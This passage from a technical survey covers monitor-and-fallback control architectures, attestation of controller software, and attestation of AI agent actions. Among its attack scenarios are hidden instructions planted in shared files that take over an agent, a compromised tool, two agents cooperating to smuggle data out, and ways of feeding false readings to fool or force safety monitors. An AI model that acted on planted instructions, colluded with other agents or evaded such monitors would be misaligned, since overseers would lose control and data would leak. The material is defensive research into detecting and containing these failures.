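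Al-Eryani simulated the attack on a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, which can tolerate one false channel. With two false channels, a monitor designed to stay off whenever a harmless explanation fit the readings never triggered in 30 steps, while the load left the safe set at step 16 and reached 52.9 times the limit. A monitor using an ordinary least-squares estimate triggered in time, at step 14. But the harmless trajectory produces the same readings, so that monitor would also have taken control away unnecessarily in the harmless case.

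### Tolerating more false channels

The monitor only has to detect whether the system is about to break a limit, which doesn't require the whole state. If the limit applies to Hx, a quantity computed from the state x, then a hidden change z does no harm as long as Hz = 0. On the six-cell ring, this raises the number of tolerable false channels from one to two if the limit concerns a single cell, and to three if it concerns the total load, because the hidden changes cancel out in the total. If the limit concerns three of the cells, the number stays at one. Part of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee, since a limit on the total allows a single cell to overload.

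Measurements that the attacker cannot reach, such as counters kept by the base stations themselves, help more. With three counters, the ring tolerates two false channels if any channel can be false. If only the phone-based channels can be false, it tolerates all six, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the phones. Two counters on opposite sides of the ring do not determine the state, and the ring still tolerates only one false channel. Two neighboring counters did better, so an operator has to calculate where to put them.

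The theorem assumes an unusually well-informed attacker who knows A and C exactly. The false readings revealed the attack in 92% of trials when the attacker's model had an error of 1%, and in 76% when the error was 0.5%. The theorem also assumes that the attacker uses the same channels throughout.

### Why an attacker may still force the fallback

When the readings have two explanations, a monitor can trigger if any state that fits them lies outside the trigger region. Without noise, the true state is always among those candidates, so the monitor can't miss a real danger. In the simulated attack, this monitor triggered at step 13, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit.

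The attacker now decides when the primary controller loses control, by pushing the system along the hidden direction until one of the candidate states reaches the threshold. No monitor that reads only those channels can prevent this. The network ends up stuck with its fallback instead of overloaded.

Noise makes this worse. Al-Eryani proves that the cautious monitor leaves the primary controller free to work inside a radius τ₀ only if

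γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀)

where v bounds the noise, τ is the trigger radius, and γ measures how visible the least visible safety-relevant change remains after the removal of any 2q channels. On the six-cell ring γ is 0.913 and the gap between the radii is 0.1, so the noise may reach about 0.046. Above that the network is still safe, but the monitor may take control away when nothing is wrong.

An attacker may not need false data, because phones that make real connections create real load and report it accurately, with valid signatures. In a separate simulation, the fallback coped with two extra sessions per period in one cell but failed with five. The monitor had accurate data and triggered correctly, but the fallback had too little capacity.

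The fallback therefore has to be something the operator can tolerate for hours. It also has to be intact, because an attacker who has altered it may be able to choose when it takes over.

### Chattering

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback never gives control back once it has taken over. That is hard to accept if false alarms are common. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of how the aviation standard was revised, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues say that it may be desirable to return control once the system is back in its normal region, but that engineers then have to prevent chattering.

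*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines chattering as switching between modes frequently, but a finite number of times, in a given period, and states that it can be hard on actuators. For example, suppose the learned program raises the tank's level by 5 centimeters a minute, and the town's consumption lowers it by 5 centimeters a minute when the pump is off. The monitor takes control from the program above 3.7 meters and returns it below that level.

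| Minute | Level (m) | In control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.68 | learned program |
| 1 | 3.73 | fallback |
| 2 | 3.68 | learned program |
| 3 | 3.73 | fallback |

Control switches 60 times an hour, and the pump starts 30 times. The water never comes near 4 meters, but the pump won't last long.

The usual cure is to set separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back, which engineers call hysteresis. If control returns to the learned program only when the level is below 3.2 meters, the fallback stays in control for 11 minutes while the level drops from 3.73 to 3.18 meters. Under the learned program, the level then takes another 11 minutes to reach the upper threshold. Control now switches five or six times an hour.

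Desai and colleagues use a stricter "safer" region for switching back, chosen so that the primary controller keeps control for at least one period Δ. This minimum is modest enough that the pump in the table also meets it with a period of one minute, so a designer has to place the safer region well inside the safe one.

Another cure is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in control for, say, 15 minutes regardless of the water level. By itself this can fail on a night when nobody uses water, because the level will still be 3.73 meters when the time is up. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) combines time and state by requiring the risk to stay acceptable for T seconds without a break before control switches back. Behavior trees arrange a robot's controllers by priority, and the paper proves under what conditions the robot reaches its goal. The proof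 still holds with the waiting rule, because the rule moves some states from the learned controller to the one that reduces risk, and together the two still cover the same states.

Frequent switching can also do more than wear out a pump. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out, switching between two controllers that are each stable can make the whole system unstable. Take two controllers that act on a position error p and a velocity v:

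Controller A: p′ = 0.5p + 2v, v′ = 0.5v
Controller B: p′ = 0.5p, v′ = 2p + 0.5v

Either controller alone eventually brings both p and v to zero. If the two controllers alternate at every step, starting with A from p = 0 and v = 1, then after four steps p is 4.5 and v is about 19. A minimum dwell time prevents this growth by letting each controller reduce the error before the next switch.

Jäger and colleagues don't use a dwell time. Their robot returns control once the Lyapunov function V has fallen below a fraction of its bound, and they argue that the system is then stable however often it switches. The argument is sound for switches between verified fallbacks that all make V fall. It can't cover the primary controller, because nobody has proved anything about it, so the system still depends on the forward condition when that controller is running. Changing the fraction from 1.0 to 0.8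 had no systematic effect in their simulations, probably because the return region was already far from the point where the monitor triggers.

### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues consider when to give control back to the primary controller and how to make that controller less likely to repeat its mistake. They prove little about either, but they make clear that safety requires never returning control in a state where the forward condition would immediately take it away. Any return rule that meets this requirement is safe, and the choice among such rules affects only how well the system performs.

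They offer two reverse switching rules. The first, used for a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, simulates the primary controller from the current state for a number of steps and returns control if the forward condition would not trigger in that time. The second, used for a rover among obstacles, returns control when the state is more than a distance ε from the nearest state where the monitor would trigger. The printed formula takes the largest such distance, but only the smallest makes sense. Changing the number of steps or ε made little difference in their experiments.

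While the fallback is in control, the primary controller, a neural network, runs in shadow mode. It proposes a command at every step, but the system does not execute it. A simulation predicts what each command would have done. The training algorithm gives the command a large penalty if it would have taken the system out of the recoverable set, and an ordinary performance score otherwise. The network learns from these examples until it regains control.

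The penalty matters. For the pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained networks with two learning algorithms, for a million steps in all. In one version, the fallback's safe command replaced each dangerous one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own dangerous command and the penalty. In runs from 1,000 random starting states, the networks trained on replacements gave a dangerous command every time, and those trained with penalties never did. A network trained only on corrected commands apparently doesn't learn which of its own are dangerous. These results are from the initial training, but the retraining uses the same penalty.

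*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favors retraining on the fallback's actual commands, because this needs no simulation and takes less computation. Either way, nobody has tested the retrained program in service, and because the software has changed, a reference value recorded for the old network will no longer match.

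### Returning at once, in steps, or after a reset

Automatic return suits brief faults. In most configurations, the delivery robot was back under its primary controller within a few seconds, faster than any operator could have switched it back. In three runs on a city route with a learned controller, each run had one intervention, and the longest lasted 1.05 seconds.

If the fault persists, automatic return produces a slow version of chattering. The tank with thresholds at 3.7 and 3.2 meters would need the fallback every 22 minutes, or about 24,000 times a year. If one emergency switchover in 10,000 fails, the tank would flood two or three times a year, even if every return followed the rule. A designer should therefore allow only a few automatic returns.

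Restoring authority in steps limits what a controller can do while it is still under suspicion. *GATE-DT* scores each proposed action on six kinds of evidence, including how fresh and how secure the data are, and combines the scores in a weighted product, so a zero on any one blocks the action. Each score must also reach its own minimum. The system cuts the agent's authority within 24 to 61 milliseconds of detecting a violation. It restores the highest level 56 to 118 seconds after a disruption ends, and must first settle any transaction it could not complete or reverse.

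In the hardest scenario, 1.9% of executed actions were unsafe, compared with 8.8% for the same agent without these controls. With the controls, wrongly held actions rose from 0.9% to 4.1%, and completed orders fell from 96.1% to 94.2%. Very little of the improvement came from changing the agent's authority level. With authority fixed at the highest level and the other checks in place, 2.5% of actions were unsafe. Without the gate that enforces vetoes and authority, 8.4% were unsafe.

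The experiment also made the return easy. Every disruption ended at minute 20 of a 30-minute run, so the steps were never tested against a fault that seemed to be over and then came back, which is the case where they would be most useful. The experiment also didn't vary how long the evidence has to stay good before each step. And a step tests a controller only on what that step allows it to do, so a pump program that fails at peak demand may work perfectly while it is allowed to run the pump only at night.

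With latching, the fallback keeps control until a person resets the system, which gives someone a chance to find the cause before the fault can recur. Some breaches end the operation, so there is nothing to return to. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a cargo drone that ends its flight when it crosses the boundary of its permitted area.

The harm from latching depends on how often the monitor triggers unnecessarily. If there is one false alarm a week and a technician takes two hours to come, the tank spends 104 hours a year under its fallback for no reason. Automatic return after 11 minutes would reduce this to under 10 hours. Latching also helps an attacker who can force the switch, because one short attack causes an outage of hours, whereas with automatic return the attacker has to keep attacking. A manual reset is only as useful as the investigation before it, and a technician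 who presses the button after seeing a normal water level has no more information than the automatic rule uses.

For the tank, a sensible compromise is to return control automatically once or twice, then latch. An aircraft near the ground has less room for a second attempt, and an agent that makes payments may do irreversible harm in one attempt, so both should latch sooner.

### Fewer needless fallbacks

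Switching back causes much less trouble if the monitor triggers less often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces needless fallbacks in self-driving cars.

When a command fails the check, the monitor reports which limit the command would break and requests another from the learned software. If the new command passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The safety proof only has to cover the cases where the car carries out the original command, the new one or the fallback's. Either of the first two must pass the check before the car carries it out, and the fallback's command is assumed to be safe. The theorem does not account for time, but waiting for a second command adds to the delay δ, so the monitor has to begin earlier.

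The monitor may also use some of the learned software's results. The older Perception Simplex brakes for any nearby obstacle the learned software missed, even one in the next lane, because its monitor has no lane information. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the learned lane detection. They prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. If obstacle detection depends on a learned function, the monitor must not use that function's output, because one fault could cause errors in both the primary controller and the monitor.

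Each design ran ten times with a missed obstacle in the neighboring lane. The older design completed the route once and the new one seven times, without a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the learned software alone and stopped every time with either design. In a different simulator, where the planner could respond to the monitor's limits, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. No experiment combined the two methods in one car.

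However, the new design is riskier than the older one when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. If both functions fail, the probability of unsafe driving is f₁ in the older design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ in the new one. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all 0.5, those probabilities are 50% and 62.5%, compared with 75% without a monitor. Bansal and colleagues consider joint failures outside the guarantee of either design. But the two functions read the same sensors, so low sun or heavy rain could affect both. The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still and that no sensor fails.

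### A safe state with the cause still there

Nearly all of these return rules depend on the state of the system. The tank's return to 2.9 meters shows that the fallback works, but it is not evidence about the learned program, which had no influence on the level in the meantime. If the program overfilled the tank because of a wrong demand forecast, the forecast may still be wrong. If an attacker altered the program, the alteration is still there. If the attacker also controls the level sensor, the tank may not be at 2.9 meters.

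The simulation in the Neural Simplex Architecture tests the primary controller for only a few steps, from one state and in a model. It won't reveal a fault that appears on a certain date or after a message from an attacker. Retraining corrects mistakes that the penalty covers and the model can reproduce. It would not help if the network's inputs were false.

The theorems remain true in all these cases, because they guarantee only that the next switch to the fallback controller will work if the model is right and that controller is unchanged. The need for another switch depends on what caused the last one, and evidence about the cause has to come from outside the control loop. Fresh attestation before switching back can show whether someone has changed either controller's software, but it would not detect a bad forecast from an unaltered program. An agent restored from a checkpoint needs a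 further check, because the rollback may make an approval it has already used look unused.

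## How attestation checks the baseline, and what it cannot show

Proofs about a fallback controller apply to the machine only while the controller's software is unchanged. Attestation can detect a change before anyone has to depend on the fallback.

### One attestation, step by step

In attestation, measuring a program means computing its hash. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash completely, and nobody has a practical way to write a different program with the same hash.

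A computer starts in stages. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with three: startup code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and a kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Each stage measures the next one before starting it, because a tampered bootloader that measured itself could report any value the attacker chose. Nothing measures the first stage, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

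Many PCs and servers keep these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can extend but not overwrite. If a register contains r and the next component has the hash m, the chip replaces r with

r′ = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values before hashing them. The registers that record the boot go back to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

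To illustrate the chain with small numbers, suppose the chip computed 7r + m and kept the remainder after dividing by 97, starting from r = 0. On the computer that holds the pump's fallback, the bootloader's hash is 23, the operating system's is 58 and the fallback controller's is 41. The last column shows the case where an attacker has altered the bootloader, changing its hash to 24.

| Register after measuring | Approved software | Altered bootloader |
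|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 23 | 24 |
| Operating system | 25 | 32 |
| Fallback controller | 22 | 71 |

The verifier expects 22 and receives 71, although two of the three components are unchanged. The altered bootloader could report false hashes for everything it loads afterwards, but the 24 is already in the chain. With this toy formula, the attacker could still bring the register back to 22 by loading one more component with the hash 10. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a component would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

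The exchange with the verifier has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns the signature and a log that lists the hash of each component.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the chain from the log, and compares each hash with its reference value.

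The log needs no separate protection, because a false entry would make the final value recomputed from it differ from the signed one. The log also shows which component has changed, which the final value alone does not.

Measured boot records what the machine loads but does not block it, so a tampered fallback would start normally and the verifier would detect the tampering only afterwards. Many machines therefore combine measured boot with secure boot, which blocks any component that lacks a valid signature.

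RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, gives the parties their usual names. It is an informational document, not an internet standard, and it prescribes no protocol. For the pump, the roles might be as follows.

| Role | In the pump example |
|---|---|
| Attester | the computer that holds the fallback |
| Endorser | the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the signing key |
| Reference value provider | the company that wrote the fallback |
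| Verifier | a server at the utility |
| Relying party | the selector that connects the fallback to the pump |

The verifier uses one set of rules to decide which versions are acceptable, and the relying party uses another to decide what to do with the verifier's answer. The supplier and the verifier also need a common format for reference values. The main candidate, CoRIM, was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

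A correct nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues mention values that a machine computes at boot and stores until it has a connection. If the pump's fallback last restarted eight months ago, a fresh signature can cover measurements of what it loaded then.

### Keys for small devices

Many small controllers have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, needs only a secret number U that is unique to the device and a lock that hides it. The startup code measures the first program and computes

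s₁ = HMAC(U, H(first program))

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. It then locks U until the next restart and passes s₁ to the first program. That program measures the second one, computes

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, H(second program))

and erases s₁ before starting it. The second program signs its evidence with a key derived from s₂. The first program has its own key, which the manufacturer certifies, and uses it to sign a certificate containing the second program's key and hash.

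If an attacker alters the second program, the altered program receives a different secret, so its key is different too, and the certificate shows the wrong hash. The altered program can't compute the genuine s₂ because U is locked and s₁ is gone. Altering the first program changes both secrets.

The same device with the same code always derives the same keys, which complicates recovery. If an attacker exploits a bug to steal the second program's key, reinstalling the identical baseline leaves the stolen key valid. The engineers have to install a different version, preferably one that fixes the bug, and the verifier has to stop accepting the old key.

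### A fallback that waits

The pump's fallback may go unused for a year before it is needed. In that time an attacker can tamper with it in storage, while it loads or in memory, and a check at one of these points can miss a change made at another.

The utility can hash the stored program and its settings and compare the result with a recorded hash. This catches a replaced file and ordinary decay of the memory chip. The code that computes the hash has to be out of the attacker's reach, because a compromised operating system can return the recorded hash without reading the file.

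Measured boot covers the code that is actually loaded into memory. But if the fallback starts only when the monitor triggers, the boot, the hashing and the exchange with the verifier all add to the switching delay. The car in the braking example needed 17.35 meters with a delay of half a second. If attestation adds one second, it needs 34.15 meters, so the monitor has to trigger almost twice as far from the wall.

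A fallback that is always running and ready, as the ASTM standard requires, avoids this delay, but its boot measurement gets older the longer it runs. That measurement would not reveal code an attacker adds in memory after boot, as intruders did to a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in the Triton attack.

An easy remedy for a pump is to restart the fallback once a week. The restart clears anything that exists only in memory, produces a new measurement and shows that the fallback still starts. The pump has no fallback during the few minutes this takes, so the utility should choose a time when the tank is half full and the learned program has little to do.

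### When the network is down

Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways attestation can fail, so it is risky to depend on a connection in an emergency. In their background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier and waits for the answer. In the passport model, the machine obtains a signed result in advance and presents it when needed. The selector at the pumping station can then check the signature without contacting anyone, but the result doesn't cover changes since the verifier issued it.

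The verifier can also run at the station, even on the same machine as the relying party. Someone then has to keep the verifier's reference values up to date and protect them from tampering there.

If there is no valid result, a relying party in RFC 9334 treats the machine as noncompliant. That makes sense for a bank, which can refuse a transaction and try again later. At the pumping station, the same rule would leave the selector with a primary controller that has just exceeded its bounds and a fallback it would reject.

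A missing result and a failed comparison call for different responses. A missing result usually means a broken connection, and if the last good result is only a few hours old, accepting the fallback is probably less risky than refusing it. A failed comparison means the software differs from the baseline, so the selector needs another fallback, such as a software-free float switch that cuts the pump's power.

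The watchdog timer reboots a machine when fresh results stop arriving, so if a storm takes down the network and disrupts the primary controller at the same time, the watchdog would keep restarting the fallback while the fallback is running the pump.

### Protecting, detecting and recovering

Attestation reports a difference from the baseline but does not repair it. The 2017 draft of Regenscheid's firmware guidelines, which also cover repair, defines three properties of a machine. A machine is *protected* if its critical devices block unauthorized changes, *recoverable* if they can detect corruption and restore themselves, and *resilient* if it is both protected and recoverable.

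Protecting a device does not guarantee a fallback. Under the draft, a protected device that detects corruption but cannot repair it may stop the whole machine from starting until an administrator arrives. This keeps tampered code from running but leaves the pump without a fallback.

A hash of the pump program covers only a small part of what could go wrong. The draft lists fourteen kinds of component that may matter, including power supplies and fans with their own microcontrollers. A machine counts as resilient only if every device it needs to start up and work fully is resilient too. If a device can't check or repair itself, another device that meets the requirements may do so for it.

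For automatic recovery, the machine keeps a backup image in a separate place, such as a second memory chip. *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, a documentation page from the chip maker Microchip, says this image may be a limited version that can do little more than fetch a full update. A limited version restarts the computer but doesn't run the pump, and it is of little use when the network is down, so the backup for a fallback should be a complete copy. The page also says that only authorized staff should be able to start the recovery, which at an unattended station could mean waiting until morning.

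Regenscheid distinguishes between an authentic update and an authorized one. An update is authentic if the manufacturer signed it, and authorized if the machine's owner has given permission to install it. The owner can give permission by pressing a physical button, which malware on the machine can't do. A dishonest employee could press the button, so the building needs protection as well.

### Going back to an old version

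A program's signature stays valid even after someone finds a security hole in the program. An attacker who can't forge an update can therefore install a genuine old version and use the known hole. To prevent this, many machines reject versions below a minimum, often using a hardware counter that can only go up. But restoring a baseline may also mean installing an older version, and the counter provides no way to distinguish an engineer's repair from an attack.

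Designers reduce the conflict by giving each release a separate security number, which goes up only when a release closes a hole.

| Release | Security number | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | hole in the network code |
| 6 | 2 | closes the hole |
| 7 | 2 | better pump schedule |
| 8 | 2 | faulty pump schedule |

With the counter at 2, the machine refuses release 5 and accepts the other three. When release 8 misbehaves, the utility can go back to release 7.

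Suppose someone then finds another hole in all four, and release 9 closes it with security number 3. Once the counter reaches 3, the machine refuses every earlier release, including the backup copy of release 7 in the second memory chip. If nobody has replaced that copy, the utility will discover during an emergency that the machine won't accept it. The safe order is to install release 9 in both places, test it, and raise the counter last. Until the counter goes up, the machine still accepts releases with a known hole, so the test can't take months. If release 9 turns out to be faulty after that, the engineers have to add the security fix to the old code and issue it as release 10.

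A revocation list names the releases or signing keys that the machine must refuse, so unlike a counter, it can block release 6 and still allow release 5. But the list takes up storage, and somebody has to deliver it to every machine. It also needs its own counter, because an attacker could otherwise put back an old list.

Regenscheid's draft allows a special process for returning to an older version, and that process might require a person at the machine. This works for a pumping station that a technician can drive to, but not for a spacecraft, whose engineers have to decide before launch which old versions it will still accept.

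Restored code may also have to read settings that a newer release wrote. Under the draft, new code installed in an ordinary update should work with the existing settings, convert them or at least reset them to their defaults. Old code can't convert settings from a format introduced after it was written. If release 8 stores the pump's stop level as 300 centimeters and release 7 reads the number as 300 meters, the fallback never stops the pump. The baseline therefore has to include settings that match its code.

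### Repeating the check every minute

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep checking a machine after it has started. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, and two companies published this draft for comment in May 2026. It covers trusted execution environments, in which the processor isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The reference implementation is still to come, so there are no measurements yet of what the framework detects or how often it raises false alarms.

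The evidence comes in three layers.

| Layer | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | signed report from the processor, firmware versions | pass, fail |
| Software image | hashes and signatures of programs and models | pass, fail |
| Runtime | kernel tables, newly started programs, network connections | pass, alert, fail |

The overall verdict is the worst one from any active layer. A single fail revokes the machine's access at once, while an alert leaves access in place and notifies the operator. Operators can write the rules within a layer, but they can't change how the verdicts combine. The alert mainly lets them learn what normal behavior looks like before they enforce it.

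By default, the framework makes runtime checks every 60 seconds and counts a machine as failed if the machine sends no evidence for two intervals. An attacker who acts just after a check has about a minute before the next one. In that time the water in the tank rises by at most 5 centimeters, but a car at 10 m/s travels 600 meters. For industrial systems, Spina and colleagues advise matching the interval to the control cycle and scheduling measurements so that they don't delay control commands.

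Under the recommended recovery procedure, a failed machine loses its decryption keys, so it cannot work, and the operator deploys a replacement instead of repairing it. The replacement must pass a complete attestation and inherits no permissions. Restarting a machine also begins a new session without any of the old trust.

That suits a data center with spare servers. But a fallback that is running a pump should not stop because someone cut a network cable for two minutes, and the framework explicitly does not guarantee availability. A fail verdict is most useful while the fallback is still on standby, when the utility can replace it without interrupting control. If the fallback is already in control, a fail verdict should trigger a switch to another fallback, while a missing verdict should only raise an alarm.

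A genuine attestation report may also come from the wrong machine. A tampered fallback could forward the verifier's nonce to an untampered spare and return the spare's reply. To prevent this, the report has to include a fingerprint of the key that protects the connection, so the verifier can check that the report came from the machine it is connected to. This protection is lost if an intermediate server, such as a load balancer, decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic.

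The framework also limits who can write reference values. The platform vendor sets those for the kernel and the monitoring software, and a customer's administrator cannot override them. Otherwise an insider could install a tampered kernel and record its hash as the correct one. Someone also has to measure the appraisal rules, since a verifier with the wrong rules would sign false passes. These rules include minimum firmware versions. An authorized operator can later lower a minimum, which makes recovery easier than with a hardware counter but also lets anyone who takes over the rules allow old firmware.

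### When the controller is a large model

A learned controller consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. The weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes. Hashing 100 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes 100 seconds, which is too long for most emergencies.

Spina and colleagues encrypt the weights with a method that attaches a check value to the data, so decryption fails if someone has altered the file. Because the machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, the check needs no separate pass through the file. A key server releases the decryption key only after a successful attestation.

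Successful decryption shows that the holder of the key encrypted this file and that nobody has altered it since. An older model encrypted with the same key would also pass. The framework recommends recording the digest as evidence. For a baseline, this record is essential because the digest identifies which model the machine has loaded.

The files around the model also need to be measured. Spina and colleagues measure safety filters and system prompts (a language model's standing instructions), and they require a signed list of the databases the model may consult. Scripts that a program downloads or generates while it runs may not be measured at all, so for those the framework relies on monitoring behavior.

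The runtime layer also has gaps. An intruder with enough privileges can redirect kernel functions without changing the tables that a basic check hashes, and data can leave through a permitted connection. Attacks that change only data are even harder to notice. If an attacker changes the fallback's stop level in memory from 3 meters to 5, the tank overflows, but the program and its hash stay the same and it makes no unusual system calls. A separate program could compare such settings with the baseline, but someone has to think of each setting to check.

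### Attesting what an agent does

An attacker can also take over an AI agent by placing instructions in a document that the agent reads. This doesn't change the agent's code, so every hash still matches. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, therefore attest the agent's actions. Their system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared supercomputers, where an agent has all the permissions of the researcher who started it.

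AEGIS gives each agent a profile of authority bounds, which cover the files, network addresses, tools, running time and data exchange with other agents that its task requires. It ties these bounds to one job so that nobody can substitute a more generous profile. A collector in the kernel of each computer records the agent's system calls, such as opening a file or starting a program. Once a second, the collector signs a bundle of evidence, and a central verifier compares it with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS slows the agent, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

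Li and colleagues tested four attacks:

- hidden instructions in a shared data file;
- hidden instructions in temporary storage that several users share;
- a compromised tool;
- two agents cooperating to smuggle data out.

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The delay was this long because Li and colleagues started the attacks halfway through the one-second interval between checks. An attack at the beginning of an interval would take about twice as long to detect. Detection took 5 seconds with a 10-second interval and 50 milliseconds with a 0.1-second interval.

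The agents sent out only 50 to 519 bytes before detection, but that is enough for a password or an access key. Since AEGIS acts only after a violation, it suits bounds that an agent can break slightly without much harm. Payments and file deletions need a check before they happen.

In simulated tests, rules on file paths alone detected none of the four attacks. Limits on data volume, a list of sensitive files and comparison between agents each caught one. None of these caught the compromised tool. AEGIS detected it by matching known patterns of malicious instructions, but this component is off by default, and attackers can evade it by rewording the instructions. On the real computer, rules about sensitive files and outgoing data also flagged the compromised tool.

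AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day could trigger many needless fallbacks even at a much lower rate.

AEGIS relies on a trusted kernel and collector on each computer, and ordinary attestation can check both. The two methods therefore work best together, with hashes used to check the monitoring software and signed records used to check the agent. The profile remains the weak point because an AI model may write it from the task description, and anything the profile permits by mistake will not count as a violation. Li and colleagues want a person to review the profile when the stakes are high.

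### Attacks on the hardware and the signatures

Attestation evidence proves little if an attacker has the signing key. In 2025 several groups showed that physical access to a server can be enough to defeat its protection. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025) placed a circuit board that cost about $50 between a processor and its memory and broke the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *WireTap* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an SGX attestation key with less than $1,000 of equipment. Researchers from the same universities soon extended the attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim these products withstand such physical attacks.

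The framework by Spina and colleagues relies on the data center's own security to prevent physical attacks. It also places the appraiser inside or next to the protected environment to keep sensitive evidence from leaving it. An attacker who breaks into that environment may then control both the measurements and the verdict.

For a pumping station, a verifier that accepts any genuine chip of a certain model may be a greater danger than a key stolen from the station's own computer, since someone who can open that computer can probably also rewire the pump. An attacker could buy a machine with such a chip, extract its key at home and sign evidence for software that isn't running anywhere. Birkholz and colleagues describe a remedy in which operators register the keys of their own machines and accept no others. The attacker then has to reach one of those machines.

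The signatures will need replacing because a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the types now common in attestation, although the hash chains would remain sound. Spina and colleagues require post-quantum signatures, which should withstand such a computer, wherever the framework's users can choose the algorithm. Users can't choose it for the processor's own attestation report because the chip maker has built it in, and a controller bought today may stay in service with that chip for twenty years.

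Operators can already list which of their machines can change algorithms through an update and which need new hardware. Machines that can change should do so early, because the update that installs the new algorithm is signed with the old one. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, they can send updates too.

### Identity and safety

Birkholz and colleagues write of machines in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and in practice "good" means whatever someone recorded as the baseline. If an engineer mistakenly sets the fallback to stop the pump at 5 meters instead of 3, and the utility records that version as its baseline, every attestation will pass, but the tank will overflow whenever the fallback has to fill it. If an attacker then changed the setting to the correct 3 meters, attestation would fail because the fallback would no longer match the baseline. A learned model can also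 be flawed before anyone records it as the baseline.

In the reverse case, the software is right but the conditions around it have changed. The tank's trigger threshold was based on the water rising by at most 5 centimeters a minute. If the utility installs a stronger pump, the hashes still match, but the threshold is too high. An operator can catch some of these cases by storing, next to each reference value, the conditions under which the engineers verified the program, such as the pump model, the size of the tank and the longest switching delay. The utility can check these conditions along with the hash before the fallback goes on standby.

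## Laboratory tests of forced recovery in physical controllers

Attestation can reveal that someone has altered a controller, but it can't restore control. Malicious software can ignore a restart request, refuse an update or disable the network connection needed for the repair. Several research groups have therefore built controllers that recover even if compromised software interferes, and tested them on circuit boards, small vehicles and a laboratory helicopter.

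### Restarting before an attacker can do damage

Machines have inertia, so even an attacker with complete control of the software needs time to cause an accident. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, make use of that time. Their computer restarts from read-only memory, which removes anything an attacker has added, and does so often enough that no attacker can finish the job. The method doesn't have to detect the attack. Each cycle has five steps:

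1. The computer restarts and loads its software from the read-only memory.
2. All connections except those to the sensors and actuators stay closed. During this isolated interval the fallback controls the machine, while another program calculates how long the machine could tolerate an attacker.
3. The program sends this time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts one setting per restart and ignores any others.
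4. The connections open and the primary controller takes over.
5. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer through its reset pin, whatever the software is doing.

If the machine is so close to a limit that no safe time exists, the isolated interval continues and the fallback moves the machine away from the limit until a safe time exists. The timer is the root of trust. In the prototype, it was a small microcontroller that received a time over a link and then closed that link.

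Suppose the next restart begins after a time w and takes a time r. Abdi and colleagues prove that the attacker can't break a safety limit if three conditions hold for some recovery period h:

1. No sequence of commands can take the system out of the safe set within w + r.
2. From every state that the system could be in at w + r, the fallback keeps it in the safe set for a further time h.
3. At the end of h, the system is in the recoverable set.

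The proof divides the future into the time before the restart is complete, the recovery period, and the time after that. Each of the three conditions rules out a violation in one of these periods.

The system may be outside the calculated recoverable set when the restart ends, as long as the fallback can bring it back without breaking a limit. This helps because the calculated set is usually smaller than the real one.

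### What a slow restart does to the braking distance

In the braking example, a car traveling at 10 m/s needed 17.35 meters to stop when the switch to the fallback took half a second. Suppose instead that the fallback shares a computer with the primary controller, which takes 2 seconds to restart. According to Abdi and colleagues, the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received before the restart, and an attacker could make that command an acceleration of 2 m/s². In 2 seconds the car covers 24 meters and reaches 14 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 19.6 meters, for a total of 43.6 meters.

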